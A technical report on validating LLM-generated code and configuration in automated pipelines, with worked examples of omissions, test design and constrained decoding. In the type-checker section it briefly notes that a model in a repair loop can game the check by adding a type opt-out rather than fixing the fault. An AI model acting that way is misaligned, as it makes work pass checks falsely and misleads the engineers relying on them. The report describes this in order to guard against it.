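# Detecting plausible but wrong LLM outputs in automated engineering pipelines: validation checks and their limits

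## How the pipelines work and what a check decides

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next in a document. Engineers use LLMs to write text that other programs will read, such as source code, configuration files, simulation input files, and programs for industrial controllers. In an automated pipeline, software sends the model an instruction, runs a check on the text it returns, and passes the text on if the check finds no fault. Often nobody reads the text before the next program uses it.

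These pipelines are only as good as the procedure that checks their outputs. The essay *Automation and Validation* points out that an AI that is right 90% of the time could be very valuable to anyone able to pick out the other 10%, but this is tricky because the results are "plausible by construction". A checking procedure should therefore be judged by what we can conclude about an output that passes it.

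In this report, the *request* is the instruction, usually in ordinary language, and the *output* is the code, configuration or other structured document that the model produces. *Intent* is what the requester needs, including anything the request leaves unsaid. A *specification* is a written statement of what the output must satisfy, precise enough to check. Much of the trouble arises because a request is seldom a specification.

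### From request to acceptance

Most of these systems follow roughly the same steps:

1. A person, or another program, states the request.
2. The pipeline builds a prompt around it, adding context such as existing files, a format to follow and sometimes the tests that the output will have to pass.
3. The model generates an output.
4. One or more checks run. A *check* is any automatic procedure that accepts or rejects an output, or reports that it cannot decide.
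5. If a check fails, the pipeline sends the model a repair prompt containing the failure message, and the model tries again.
6. The loop stops when every check passes, or when it reaches a limit on attempts and returns an error.
7. The next program takes the accepted output and uses it.

Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, ran loops of this kind for up to ten repairs, using three inexpensive models on six combinations of tool and dataset. Most of the increase in outputs that passed automatic validation came from the first three or four repairs. The researchers acknowledge that compiling a program and running its tests may not fully capture whether it is semantically correct.

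In one comparison, they ran the same code-writing tool with and without the test cases in the opening prompt. With the tests, the first repair raised the completion rate by about 5%. Without them, it raised the rate by 871%, from a very low start, and after that the two versions behaved much alike. Presumably the failure messages supplied requirements that the prompt had left out. If so, a repair loop can supply only requirements that a check already contains.

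The content of the failure message also affects repair. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026), repair improved when the message told the model both where a plan had gone wrong and which commands would have been valid at that point, while giving the location alone was not enough.

A pipeline may check very little of a model's output before the next program uses it. In *An LLM-Driven Workflow for Automated Process Control Strategy Generation and Tuning* (2026), a model writes the files of a control system one task at a time. The checks confirm that each file has valid syntax, that Python-style importing works, and that the file exports the names its task declared. Files that pass become context for later tasks, and files that fail go back to the model with the original instructions and the error message. The paper states that these checks do not guarantee semantic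 correctness. A file could export a function that has the right name but computes the wrong thing, and later tasks would build on it.

Other pipelines run more checks before they accept an output. The one in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) writes definitions of cloud infrastructure. It checks the file format, runs a linter (a tool that examines a file without executing it), then deploys the infrastructure, and it accepts the file only if all three steps succeed. The deployment catches errors that the linter misses, such as an outdated machine image named in an otherwise correct file.

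### Two ways for a check to be wrong

We need a right answer to tell whether a check's verdict is mistaken. An *oracle* is any source of that answer, such as an expected value or a *reference*, which is a trusted implementation or an expert-written solution. A check's verdict falls into one of four cells when compared with the oracle.

| | The output is correct | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
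| **The check accepts** | correct acceptance | false acceptance |
| **The check rejects** | false rejection | correct rejection |

The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong outputs that pass, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of correct outputs that fail. Whoever receives the accepted outputs usually wants to know the share of *accepted* outputs that are wrong, which is easy to confuse with the false acceptance rate.

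A check's false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that it passes, can differ substantially from the share of its accepted outputs that are wrong. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, now an old model, on 458 requests for infrastructure definitions in Terraform, a widely used language for describing cloud resources. Terraform's own technical validation passed 170 of the outputs. A second check, with rules written for each request, found that 46 of those 170 did not provide what the request called for. If the second check is treated as the oracle and every technical failure counts as a wrong output, 288 + 46 = 334 outputs were wrong. Technical validation passed 46 of them, a false acceptance rate of about 14%. But those 46 made up 27% of the 170 accepted outputs. Unlike the false acceptance rate, this share depends on how many outputs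 were right to begin with. The false rejection rate can't be calculated from these numbers, because outputs that failed technical validation never reached the oracle.

Before the experiment, the researchers also had to correct 117 of the 458 rule scripts that served as the oracle, because they contained errors or were so strict that they rejected legitimate solutions. Errors in the oracle make the measured false acceptance rate less reliable.

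Those 46 outputs are *silent errors*, which produce a believable result and no failure message. Without the second check, nothing in the pipeline would have separated them from the 124 good ones.

### A storage definition with one line missing

Suppose someone asks for a place in the cloud to keep billing files. The request has four requirements: encrypt the files, block public access, store them in the Frankfurt region, and keep every file for at least 90 days. The model returns this:

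```json
{
  "name": "billing-files",
  "region": "eu-central-1",
  "encryption": "aes256",
  "public_access": "blocked"
}
```

It is tidy and easy to read, but it contains nothing about the 90 days. This is an *omission*, meaning that the output does not address a requirement at all, rather than addressing it incorrectly.

The file parses because it is valid JSON, a common text format for structured data. It is then checked against a schema, a machine-readable description of what a valid file may contain. In this example, the schema requires `name` and `region`, and lists `encryption`, `public_access` and `retention_days` as optional. Both required fields are there and every value has the right type, so the file passes. By default, according to JSON Schema's *object* reference, a file can leave out any property that the schema doesn't list under `required`. Deployment then succeeds, and so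 does a test that uploads a file and reads it back. A security scanner that looks for unencrypted or public storage finds neither.

The output has now passed five checks. Each result is correct for what the check tests, but it is still a false acceptance because the output is wrong. The error has no visible effect until a clean-up job deletes a 30-day-old invoice, and the deletion raises no error either.

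If the model had left out the region instead, the schema check would have caught it. Real interfaces have similar requirements. Terraform's documentation for Google storage marks the name and location as required, while Pulumi, a similar tool that uses ordinary programming languages, types the retention policy as optional, with no default. Making the policy optional is sensible because plenty of storage needs no retention rule. The schema has to fit every storage definition anyone might want, so it can't require a retention rule just because one request calls for it.

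JSON Schema also allows extra fields by default. If the model had written `retention_day: 90` instead of using the field name `retention_days`, the schema check would have passed that too.

The example is invented, but the fault is fairly common. Nekrasov and colleagues classified the 42 intent errors in their experiment and found that in 12 of them the output left out a necessary resource. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists partial fixes among the main reasons model-written changes to ordinary software fail validation.

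### Why correct-looking, incomplete outputs get through

LLMs produce plausible but wrong outputs partly because they learn regular patterns better than rare facts. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that next-word prediction, the first stage of training, makes errors unavoidable on facts that lack repeated support in the training data, even when that data contains no mistakes. In a simplified setting, the error rate is at least roughly the fraction of facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Regular patterns such as grammar do not have this problem. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), errors in spelling and in matching parentheses disappear as models grow, but errors about rare, arbitrary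 facts do not.

In configuration files, this means that a model almost always gets brackets and common keywords right, because they recur in file after file. The identifier of this month's machine image does not, so the model is more likely to get it wrong. Later training and access to documentation reduce these errors, so the theorem does not set a minimum error rate for a finished pipeline. It also does not fully explain the storage example, where the request stated the 90 days and the model did not need to recall them. A looser explanation is that storage definitions often have no retention rule, and a model can complete that familiar pattern without adding one.

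Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same mark as a wrong answer, so developers who select models by accuracy favour ones that guess. OpenAI compared two models on a set of factual questions. One answered almost every question and got 24% right and 75% wrong, while the other declined to answer about half and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The first model ranks higher if only accuracy is counted. In a pipeline, a guessed value looks the same in the file as a known one.

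A parser, type checker or security scanner tests whether a piece of text is acceptable, so an omission gives it nothing to test. A *judge model*, a language model asked to say whether an output is correct, can also read the request, but the evidence so far suggests that it too has trouble detecting omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built pairs of clinical notes, one sound and one with a single planted error, and measured how often a judge model scored the flawed note below the sound one. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was something added or altered, but 0.50 to 0.63 when it was something removed, where 0.50 is chance.

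Clinical notes differ greatly from configuration files, but the same difficulty with catching omissions appears elsewhere. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), a frontier model reviewed lists of acceptable answers. On lists built by an algorithm, it beat chance by 0.28 at catching entries that did not belong, but by only 0.04 at recovering missing ones. This gap does not seem inherent to reviewing, since Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors.

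Checks detect omissions better when the gap is marked or the expected content is specified. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), a test of whether models notice removed text, models did substantially better when a placeholder marked each gap. Fox and colleagues partly improved detection by first listing the facts a note should contain and then looking for each one, though their two versions of this method still found only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions. If `retention_days` is a required field in the storage file, a schema check will always catch its absence, but someone has to know beforehand that the field matters.

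The remaining reason is that a check removes only the errors it can detect, so the errors left in the accepted outputs are the ones it cannot. Beizer (1990), in *Software Testing Techniques*, called this the pesticide paradox, writing that every method of preventing or finding bugs "leaves a residue of subtler bugs" that the method is ineffective against.

Errors that pass technical validation make up a larger share of all errors as models improve. When Nekrasov and colleagues gave their model structured documentation of the configuration options, outputs passing technical validation rose from 37% to 75%, and outputs that also met the intent rose from 27% to 63%. But about a third of the outputs that were still wrong now passed technical validation, up from 14%, because the model made fewer of the easy errors that the check catches. *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments*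 (2026), a later review of such benchmarks, likewise concludes that syntax is no longer the main bottleneck for frontier models. For general programming, *CodeTD* (Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the fault is logical in about 78% of incorrect code.

A repair loop adds to the effect. In a simple example, each attempt has a 60% chance of being correct, a 30% chance of being wrong in a way the check catches, and a 10% chance of being wrong in a way it misses. With one attempt each, 100 requests yield 60 correct outputs, 30 visible failures and 10 false acceptances. With up to three repairs per request at the same odds, visible failures fall below one, while correct outputs rise to 85 and false acceptances to 14. Real repairs are not independent draws, so the exact figures mean little. But anyone tracking only visible failures would see them nearly disappear and miss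 the increase in false acceptances.

### The kinds of evidence a check can supply

Each method misses different errors, so it helps to know what kind of evidence a check produces. Most of the evidence pipelines use falls into five kinds, and many pipelines combine several.

| Evidence | What the check does | What a pass supports | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Parses the output and applies grammar, schema or type rules | The next program can read it | Whether the content fits the request |
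| Execution | Runs, deploys or simulates the output | It works without a reported failure in the cases tried | Other cases, and whether the result is right |
| Comparison | Sets results or fields against an oracle | It agrees with the oracle on the points compared | Points nobody compared, and errors in the oracle |
| Proof | Derives mathematically that the output meets a specification | The specification holds for every case it covers | Whether the specification matches the intent |
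| Judgement | Asks a person or a judge model for a verdict | A reader found no fault | Whatever the reader overlooked |

The rows are not ranked. Proof gives the firmest guarantee in the table, but it can still fail to cover what matters if the specification leaves that out. *Automation and Validation* describes collision-avoidance software with a formal proof that held only for two objects flying at precisely constant velocity and precisely the same altitude.

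## Turning a request into requirements that can be checked

The storage definition passed five checks because none of them contained the 90-day rule, even though the request stated it. To avoid this, someone has to turn the request into a list of requirements before the checks run, and then see which check, if any, covers each one. This takes four steps:

1. Split the request into single requirements, so that each can pass or fail by itself.
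2. Add what the request leaves unsaid, such as boundary values, defaults, units, and what should happen when something fails.
3. Tie each requirement to a check that would fail if the output broke it. If there is no such check, mark the requirement as unchecked.
4. Have someone other than the generator compare the list with the intent and confirm it.

For the first step, *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) recommends splitting the request until each item expresses one behaviour that concrete inputs and outputs can confirm or refute. The paper's system also labels every test with the requirement it targets, so a failed test can be traced to a particular sentence.

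This kind of link is called *traceability*, and pipelines often lack it. According to the survey *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* (2026), systems that rely entirely on an LLM to write tests keep no record of which test serves which requirement. *ReqToCode* (2026) proposes generating a named code element for each requirement. Developers refer to that element in the program and its tests, and the compiler reports any broken link. An intact link shows only that somebody connected the requirement to the code, which may still do the wrong thing.

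In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) propose a fuller record called a Verification Contract. For each requirement, it lists claims that a test could refute, the evidence each claim needs, and any open questions. A person approves the contract before any code exists. The final report then marks each requirement as verified, partially verified, violated or not verified, with no overall score. Their experiment tested other parts of the proposal, so it is still unknown whether such contracts improve decisions.

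### A pump and a sensor that can fail

Suppose someone asks for a controller program: "Run the cooling pump when the tank is above 80 degrees, and raise an alarm if the temperature sensor fails." The model returns two lines:

```
Pump  := Temp > 80.0;
Alarm := SensorFault;
```

The program compiles and does what the request literally says. A list for the same request might look like this:

| | Requirement | Where it comes from | Check |
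|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A stopped pump starts above 80, but not at exactly 80 | Request ("above") | 80.0 leaves it off, 80.1 starts it |
| 2 | A running pump keeps running until the temperature falls below 75 | Added; the process engineer chose 75 | 75.0 keeps it running, 74.9 stops it |
| 3 | `Temp` is in degrees Celsius | Added from the sensor's data sheet | A simulated sensor at 25 °C gives 25.0 |
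| 4 | The alarm is on during a sensor fault | Request | Force the fault signal and read the alarm |
| 5 | The pump runs during a sensor fault, whatever the reading | Added; the process engineer confirmed it | Fault signal on, reading 20, pump on |
| 6 | The pump moves enough water to cool the tank | Added | Unchecked; needs a test on the plant |

The program meets requirements 1 and 4 and breaks 2 and 5. Whether it meets requirement 3 depends on the code that reads the sensor. Breaking requirement 5 is the dangerous failure, because if the broken sensor reads 0, the alarm sounds but the pump stays off while the tank heats up.

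Requirement 1 shows why the list needs exact boundary values. If the model had written `>=` (80 or above) instead of `>` (strictly above 80), the tests at 70 and 90 degrees would still pass. Only the test at exactly 80.0 would fail.

Adding a requirement can also raise a new question. Now that the pump starts and stops at different temperatures, the list should cover what the pump does if the controller restarts at 78 degrees.

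### A checklist for omissions

Omissions in a request are hard to notice by rereading it, so a fixed list of things that people and models tend to forget is helpful. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a model such a checklist for programs that run on programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that repeatedly read sensors and set outputs. Developers wrote the checklist, and the model applies it to the request and the candidate program together. For each item, the model must record a pass or propose a concrete revision.

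One item asks whether anything drives each published output. A program can declare an output called `Alarm` and never assign it a value, and it will still compile. The reviewing model therefore follows each required signal through the program to the output where it should appear. Other items cover:

- whether each comparison is strict, and what happens in the remaining case
- which values the program keeps between passes and which it recalculates
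- commands that must never be on together
- whether the program goes on regulating from a faulty sensor
- which state is safe after a fault or reset
- which output wins when two conditions hold at once

The last item matters in one of their refinery test cases, where the required setpoint is 500 for low flow and 2500 for a transmitter fault, and the fault takes priority. A competing system's program compiled, but its second assignment overwrote the fault value whenever flow was also low. SemaPLC's first attempt also compiled, but it used one setpoint for both causes. A test that forced low flow got 2500 instead of 500, and this test, rather than the checklist review, led to the repair.

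The checklist had a modest measured benefit. On 65 tasks with one model, adding the checklist review raised average agreement with the reference outputs from 23.1 to 30.3 out of 100. The share of checks for which a required output was missing fell from 41.3% to 35.7%. The researchers did not repeat the runs, so part of the difference could be chance. They also warn that code and tests that a model derives from the same request can contain the same misinterpretation.

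### Who should write the list

A person who knows the plant can explain intent that isn't recorded in any file, but people also leave things out. In *AfterVibe*, Paltenghi and Chandra (2026) had a fresh agent rebuild 72 real code changes, each from a written description alone. The agent scored an average of 4.23 out of 6 when it worked from the developers' own code-review summaries, and 5.06 when it worked from requirements that a model had extracted from the original coding session. In one case, the developer's summary did not distinguish a failed read from a failed delete, and the rebuilt code merged the two. The comparison is a little unfair to the developers, because they wrote their summaries for reviewers who had the code in front of them.

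The generating model is the easiest choice to write the list of requirements, but if it has misread the request, it will probably repeat the misreading in the list. A model that takes "above 80" to mean "80 or above" may write `>=` in the program and then a test that expects the pump to run at exactly 80. The test passes because it contains the same mistake as the program. A repair loop can't fix this, and if the program were correct, the loop might change it to fit the wrong test.

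Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much a model's earlier code affects its tests. They collected faulty programs from five mostly small models, keeping only programs that failed no more than half of the reference tests. Each model then wrote tests for the faulty programs. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written afresh from the task description.

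Much of the effect seems to come from showing the models the code. In fresh conversations, showing the code alongside the description lowered detection by an average of 13.2 percentage points. Adding the description to the code raised detection by only 1.9 points, which suggests that the models were mostly inferring the requirements from the program. Asking them to reason step by step or to verify their own tests did not remove the gap. Even deliberately vague descriptions without the code led to better detection than descriptions shown with it.

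A separate model avoids this problem if it works from the request and has not seen the output. Sion and April had one model build a program and write tests for it, then had the same model write tests in a fresh conversation, as a verifier. The builder's tests caught 85.1% of the faults planted in three small services. The verifier's tests caught 90.6% when it saw only the specification, and 95.4% after it also studied the code and added more tests. A verifier from another company, following the same two stages, did no better than the builder, but that was only one pair of models, and the second model may simply have been weaker.

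The builder's programs were correct in all 15 runs, so this gain came from testing things the builder had not thought to test. The experiment therefore could not show whether a fresh conversation also corrects misreadings, and Paltenghi and Chandra's results give reason to doubt that it does. When two agents worked separately from the same requirements and both failed, their code was almost as similar (0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1) as when both succeeded (0.89). A gap in the requirements can lead separate runs to the same wrong program, so agreement between runs is weak evidence that the requirements were complete. Varying the form of the requirements may help. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) found that two wrong formal specifications shared the same error less often when a model wrote them in different languages.

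Independent tests can also be wrong. Under 1% of the tests from the best verifier in Sion and April's study were incorrect, but rejecting every program that failed a test would still have blocked a correct program in 8 of the 15 runs. Most of the incorrect tests in the study required behaviour that the specification had left open.

On this evidence, it is sensible to have a separate model draft the list from the request alone, then have the requester answer its open questions and confirm the result. The requester should review the checks as well as the wording. When engineers audited the 117 controller tasks that Tu and colleagues took from an earlier benchmark, they found defective checks in 43. The defects corrected during the review included wrong constants, contradictions, and conditions that were always true.

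An independent list of acceptance conditions can also be too coarse. Paltenghi and Chandra wrote their conditions separately from the requirements they were judging, to avoid a circular test. When they had a model delete about half of each code change, the conditions still passed in 47% of cases.

### Scoring a specification against concrete cases

One way to test a list of requirements is to try it on examples whose right answers are known. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verus-SpecGym* for formal specifications, which state requirements in logic so that a program can check them. They gave models 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and asked for a specification of each problem rather than a solution.

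One part of a specification here defines which inputs are valid, and the other defines which outputs are correct. Each part can be too strict or too loose, so the evaluator needs four kinds of test case. The researchers illustrate them with the task of finding the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from zero, or returning −1 if the number is absent.

| The specification must | Example | A faulty specification that fails |
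|---|---|---|
| accept valid inputs | 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | Requires each number to be strictly larger than the last |
| reject invalid inputs | 3, 2, 3 | Checks only the length of the list |
| accept correct outputs | −1 when searching the first list for 24 | Allows only positions inside the list |
| reject wrong outputs | Position 3 when searching the first list for 20 | Accepts any position that holds a 20 |

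The cases came from the site's official tests and from "hacks", inputs that competitors wrote to break each other's programs. A specification counted as correct only if it gave the right verdict on every case. Gemini 3.1 Pro managed this on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%, while three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%. Newer models have replaced the leading three, so the scores now matter less than the kinds of error.

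GPT-5.3 Codex scored 58% when the evaluator used both cases that a specification should accept and cases it should reject. With only the cases to accept, it would have scored 77%. A requirement list also needs cases to reject, because a check tested only on good outputs may accept almost anything.

GPT-5.3 Codex could solve many of the problems it specified wrongly. Of the 187 such problems for which the researchers could also test its code, it solved 153 in Python. In one problem, the output had to be the best rectangle that a set of sticks could form. The model wrote a function to compare rectangles but never called it, so its specification accepted any rectangle the sticks could form. Leaving a controller output undriven is the same kind of omission.

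The researchers also asked GPT-5.3 Codex to judge its own specifications. Of the 527 that compiled, the evaluator accepted 336 and rejected 191. The model accepted 49 of the 191 that the evaluator had rejected, a false acceptance rate of about 26%, and rejected 26 of the 336 that the evaluator had accepted. About 14% of the 359 specifications the model approved were therefore wrong. The true share may be higher, since some of the 336 could contain errors that no test case exposed.

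### When the pipeline should ask

A model can't work out some requirements from the request or from any file it can read. *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* tested this with three web applications, each made of several programs that run together. The researchers removed the developers' deployment files and had GPT-5.3 Codex write new ones from the rest of the code. All three applications then ran and answered a test request correctly, one after a version number was fixed.

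The model found the right ports, services and connections in all three applications, but it never divided the network into separate zones. In both applications where the developers had kept an internal port private, it opened that port to the host machine. The test requests still passed because they only used connections that were supposed to work. Code can show which services connect to each other, but it rarely shows which connections must be blocked.

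The researchers sort the information needed for a deployment into four groups. Some facts are visible in the files, and others can be derived by combining several files. Some values are not fixed by the files, such as a missing password, which can be anything as long as every service uses the same one. The last group depends on intent alone, such as which services the public may reach. The researchers propose writing a specification that covers only what the files can't settle, and labelling every generated setting as coming from the files, the specification, or a default that a person should review. They have not yet tested this proposal, and the three applications were small public examples that may have been in the model's training data.

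A pipeline should ask for clarification when two readings of the request would produce different behaviour, the available information doesn't settle which is meant, and a wrong guess would have serious consequences or be hard to notice. In the pump example, what happens during a sensor fault meets all three conditions, but the name of an internal variable meets none. *CONTRA* (2026) uses the first condition as a filter, asking only questions whose answers would change what the program does. Across four coding agents, it identified necessary questions more accurately than the methods it was compared with. The paper also notes that models often fail to ask necessary questions when the decision to ask is left to them.

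Working from the specification before seeing the code also seems to help verifiers identify open questions. Sion and April's verifiers produced at least one in 91% of runs at that stage, but all of them missed the question of whether an administrator may read other people's documents, which Sion and April had used as an example of an open question.

Even a good question may go unanswered. In *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of how well coding agents ask for clarification, the simulated user gives the same reply to every question it can't match to a requirement, telling the agent to follow standard best practices. The agent still has to choose, and should record its choice as a default. If nobody is available to answer and the choice matters, the pipeline can return the question instead of an output.

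## Checking format, types and compilation

Some checks concern only the form of an output, such as whether a file parses, a field holds a number, or a program compiles. They take milliseconds or seconds and don't require running the output. They also don't require knowing what the request was, so they are easy to automate but miss many errors.

### How a schema check works

Take a calendar assistant that must return a meeting as JSON. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, used a schema for this with six required details, including a date, a start time and a duration in minutes. A validator compares an output with such a schema roughly as follows:

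1. It parses the text. A missing bracket, or a comma before a closing bracket, ends the check here.
2. It confirms that the outermost value has the right type, in this case an object (a set of named fields).
3. It confirms that every required field is present and, if the schema forbids extra fields, rejects any field that the schema doesn't list.
4. It tests each value against the rules for that field. The duration must be a whole number of at least 1, and the date must follow the pattern of four digits, two digits and two digits, with hyphens between them.
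5. It repeats this inside nested objects and lists, and reports where each violation is and which rule it broke.

Each rule is exact but narrow. The date rule accepts 2026-99-99, and the duration rule accepts 180 when the request was for 30 minutes.

### Restricting the model to valid output

A pipeline can run this check after the model has finished, or it can use the schema to limit what the model is able to write in the first place. The second method is *constrained decoding*. A model writes one *token* (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time, and for each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Constrained decoding changes those probabilities before the software picks a token:

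1. Before generation starts, the software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid text.
2. At each position, it finds the tokens that could continue the text so far towards a valid document. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes computing these sets once per schema, which leaves only a table lookup for each token.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
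4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and picks a token.

Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, gives the formula, which in simplified notation is:

q(v) = p(v) · 1[v allowed] / Z

Here p(v) is the model's original probability for token v, and 1[v allowed] is 1 if the grammar allows v and 0 otherwise. Z is the total original probability of all allowed tokens.

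Suppose a model has to copy a temperature of 350 K from a data sheet, but the schema allows only "C" or "F" as the unit. This is an easy mistake to make, and an example schema in OpenAI's *Structured outputs* guide has the same two options. The model has written the number 350 and reaches the unit:

| Next token | p(v) | Allowed | q(v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.95 | no | 0 |
| C | 0.03 | yes | 0.75 |
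| F | 0.01 | yes | 0.25 |
| all others | 0.01 | no | 0 |

Z is 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04, so the probability of "C" becomes 0.03 / 0.04 = 0.75. The most likely result is a valid file with a temperature of 350 °C, 273 degrees too high. Without the constraint, the model would almost certainly have written "K", the schema check would have failed, and someone would have learned that the schema needs a third unit.

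*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that rescaling changes the model's choices most when Z is small, meaning the allowed tokens held little of the original probability. A small Z is therefore a warning sign, and a team that runs its own model could record Z for each value and review the values where it is low. However, Z can also be low just because the model would have formatted the text differently.

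The mask also ignores how probable the tokens after the next one are. Suppose a schema allows two steel grades, "304" and "316L". The model starts with 304 with probability 0.4 and then always stops. It starts with 316 with probability 0.6 but then adds the L only 5% of the time, so the complete value "316L" has a probability of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for "304". But 316 is a legal beginning, so the constrained decoder picks it 60% of the time and then has to add the L. It therefore returns "316L" more often than "304", although "304" is about 13 times as likely under the model.

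*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states the general result that masking keeps the output within the grammar but doesn't choose among valid texts according to the model's own probabilities. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example with 17 valid strings that a model rates equally likely. Each should come up 1 time in 17, but under masking they don't.

According to *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026), the guarantee of valid form applies only to text that the model completes, and it does not ensure that the model will finish. OpenAI's guide warns that a refusal, or a reply cut off at the length limit, may not match the schema. So the pipeline still has to check that the reply is complete and parse it.

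### What type checkers, compilers and linters add

Source code has more structure than a data file, so tools can check more of it without running it. Here is a Python function that a model might write to average some flow readings:

```python
def mean_flow(readings: list[float]) -> float:
    total = sum(readings)
    return total / (len(readings) - 1)
```

A function meant to average readings divides by one less than the number of readings, so for 10, 20 and 30 it returns 30 instead of 20. It still passes all of the checks below.

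| Check | How it works | A mistake here that it would catch | What it can't exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | Applies the language's grammar | A missing bracket | Anything wrong that is correctly written |
| Type checker | Works out what type of value each expression has | Returning text instead of a number | A wrong value of the right type |
| Compiler | Translates the program into a form a machine can run | Depends on the language | Wrong formulas, endless loops, many crashes |
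| Linter | Looks for patterns that often indicate mistakes | A variable that the function sets but never uses | Mistakes that match no pattern |

Successful compilation rules out many more errors in some languages than in others. Rust's compiler checks types and, outside code marked as unsafe, prevents a program from using memory that it has already released. Python's compilation step checks little beyond syntax. If the model had misspelled `readings` in the last line, Python would still compile the file, and the error would appear only when that line ran. A separate type checker would find it beforehand.

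Type checkers for Python and TypeScript also let a programmer opt out of checks, for instance by giving a value the type `Any`. In a repair loop, a model can remove an error message by adding an opt-out instead of fixing the fault. A simple rule that rejects new opt-outs prevents this.

Developers can help a type checker catch more errors by defining narrower types. For example, if Celsius and Kelvin temperatures are separate types instead of plain numbers, passing one where a function expects the other is a type error. But code that labels a Kelvin reading as Celsius still compiles.

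Linters sometimes catch omissions. For example, a rule against unused functions could flag the uncalled comparison function in the rectangle problem. But linters work by rules of thumb, so they also flag some correct code. It is sensible to reject outputs only when they break rules that rarely give false alarms, and to treat other violations as warnings.

### How often valid outputs contain wrong values

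Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, then compared every value in the returned JSON with a reference answer. Most of the 5,324 texts were Wikipedia passages, and the rest were accurate transcripts of scanned documents and meeting recordings. Across all sources, every model returned JSON that parsed and matched the schema more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. On the Wikipedia passages, GPT-5.4 matched the schema almost every time but got every value in the object right only 48.6% of the time.

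The errors look reasonable. In one meeting, the target market was people aged 15 to 35, and a model wrote 25 to 35.

Part of the gap comes from strict marking. "United States" is marked wrong if the reference has "American", and a correct list is marked wrong if its order differs from the reference. When the researchers gave partial credit for overlapping words, GPT-5.4's overall score rose from 79.8% to 86.9%. They also turned off the models' reasoning where they could, and newer models have since been released.

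Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, avoided most of the ambiguity by using restaurant orders and a small fixed menu. The best of four open models matched the schema on all 300 orders but got only 81% to 83% exactly right. Another model accepted a burger with pineapple, which the menu didn't offer. It also turned "two vegan bowls, only one with avocado" into two bowls with avocado. No general-purpose schema would catch the second error, because two bowls with avocado is a valid order.

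### Whether enforcing a schema improves the content

Several studies have run the same models with and without an enforced schema. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Luv Verma, 2026) tested function calls, where a model must choose a function and fill in its arguments. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt. Ray tested three small models on short reasoning problems, and one of them on the calendar task as well. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested how six models from the leading companies filled in schemas from 35 PDF documents.

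| Test | Valid, without → with enforcement (%) | Correct, without → with enforcement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Luv Verma, Qwen3-8B | 84.5 → 100 | 52.0 → 57.5 |
| Luv Verma, Llama-3.1-8B | 100 → 100 | 55.5 → 55.5 |
| Chavan, Llama-3.2-1B | 78.6 → 100 | 77.1 → 98.6 |
| Li, best model | 100 → 100 | 83.0 → 81.3 |
| Ray, reasoning problems | 61.5 → 100 | 19.7 → 11.0 |
| Ray, calendar | 100 → 100 | 91.5 → 48.0 |
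| Singh and colleagues, GPT-5.4 on meetings | 86.9 → 80.8 | 18.0 → 17.3 |
| Ferguson and colleagues, six models | 51 → 37 | 4.6 → 3.0 |

Each study defines "correct" differently, so the figures are comparable along a row but not down a column.

The gains seem to come from answers that were already right but badly formatted. In Chavan's receipt task, two models wrote prices as text, sometimes with a dollar sign. With the constraint, they wrote the prices as numbers, and these were correct. Luv Verma's function-calling results fit this explanation, since the schema produced no gain for the two models whose calls were already valid.

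Some of the accuracy loss probably occurs because the schema leaves no place for the model's reasoning. In a smaller test, the models Ray tested got 26.8% of problems right when the schema had only an answer field, 36.5% when it also had a reasoning field, and 40.7% when they solved the problem in free text and then put the answer into JSON. The loss also varies a lot between models. On school maths problems, Luv Verma found that enforcing JSON, compared with merely asking for it, lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

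In the calendar task, the model only had to copy the details, so lack of room doesn't explain its errors. Of the 104 meetings it got wrong under enforcement, the duration was the only mistake in 102. One request for 30 minutes with Leo became a valid 180-minute meeting. The cause is unclear. Ray tested only models with up to 3 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for large ones.

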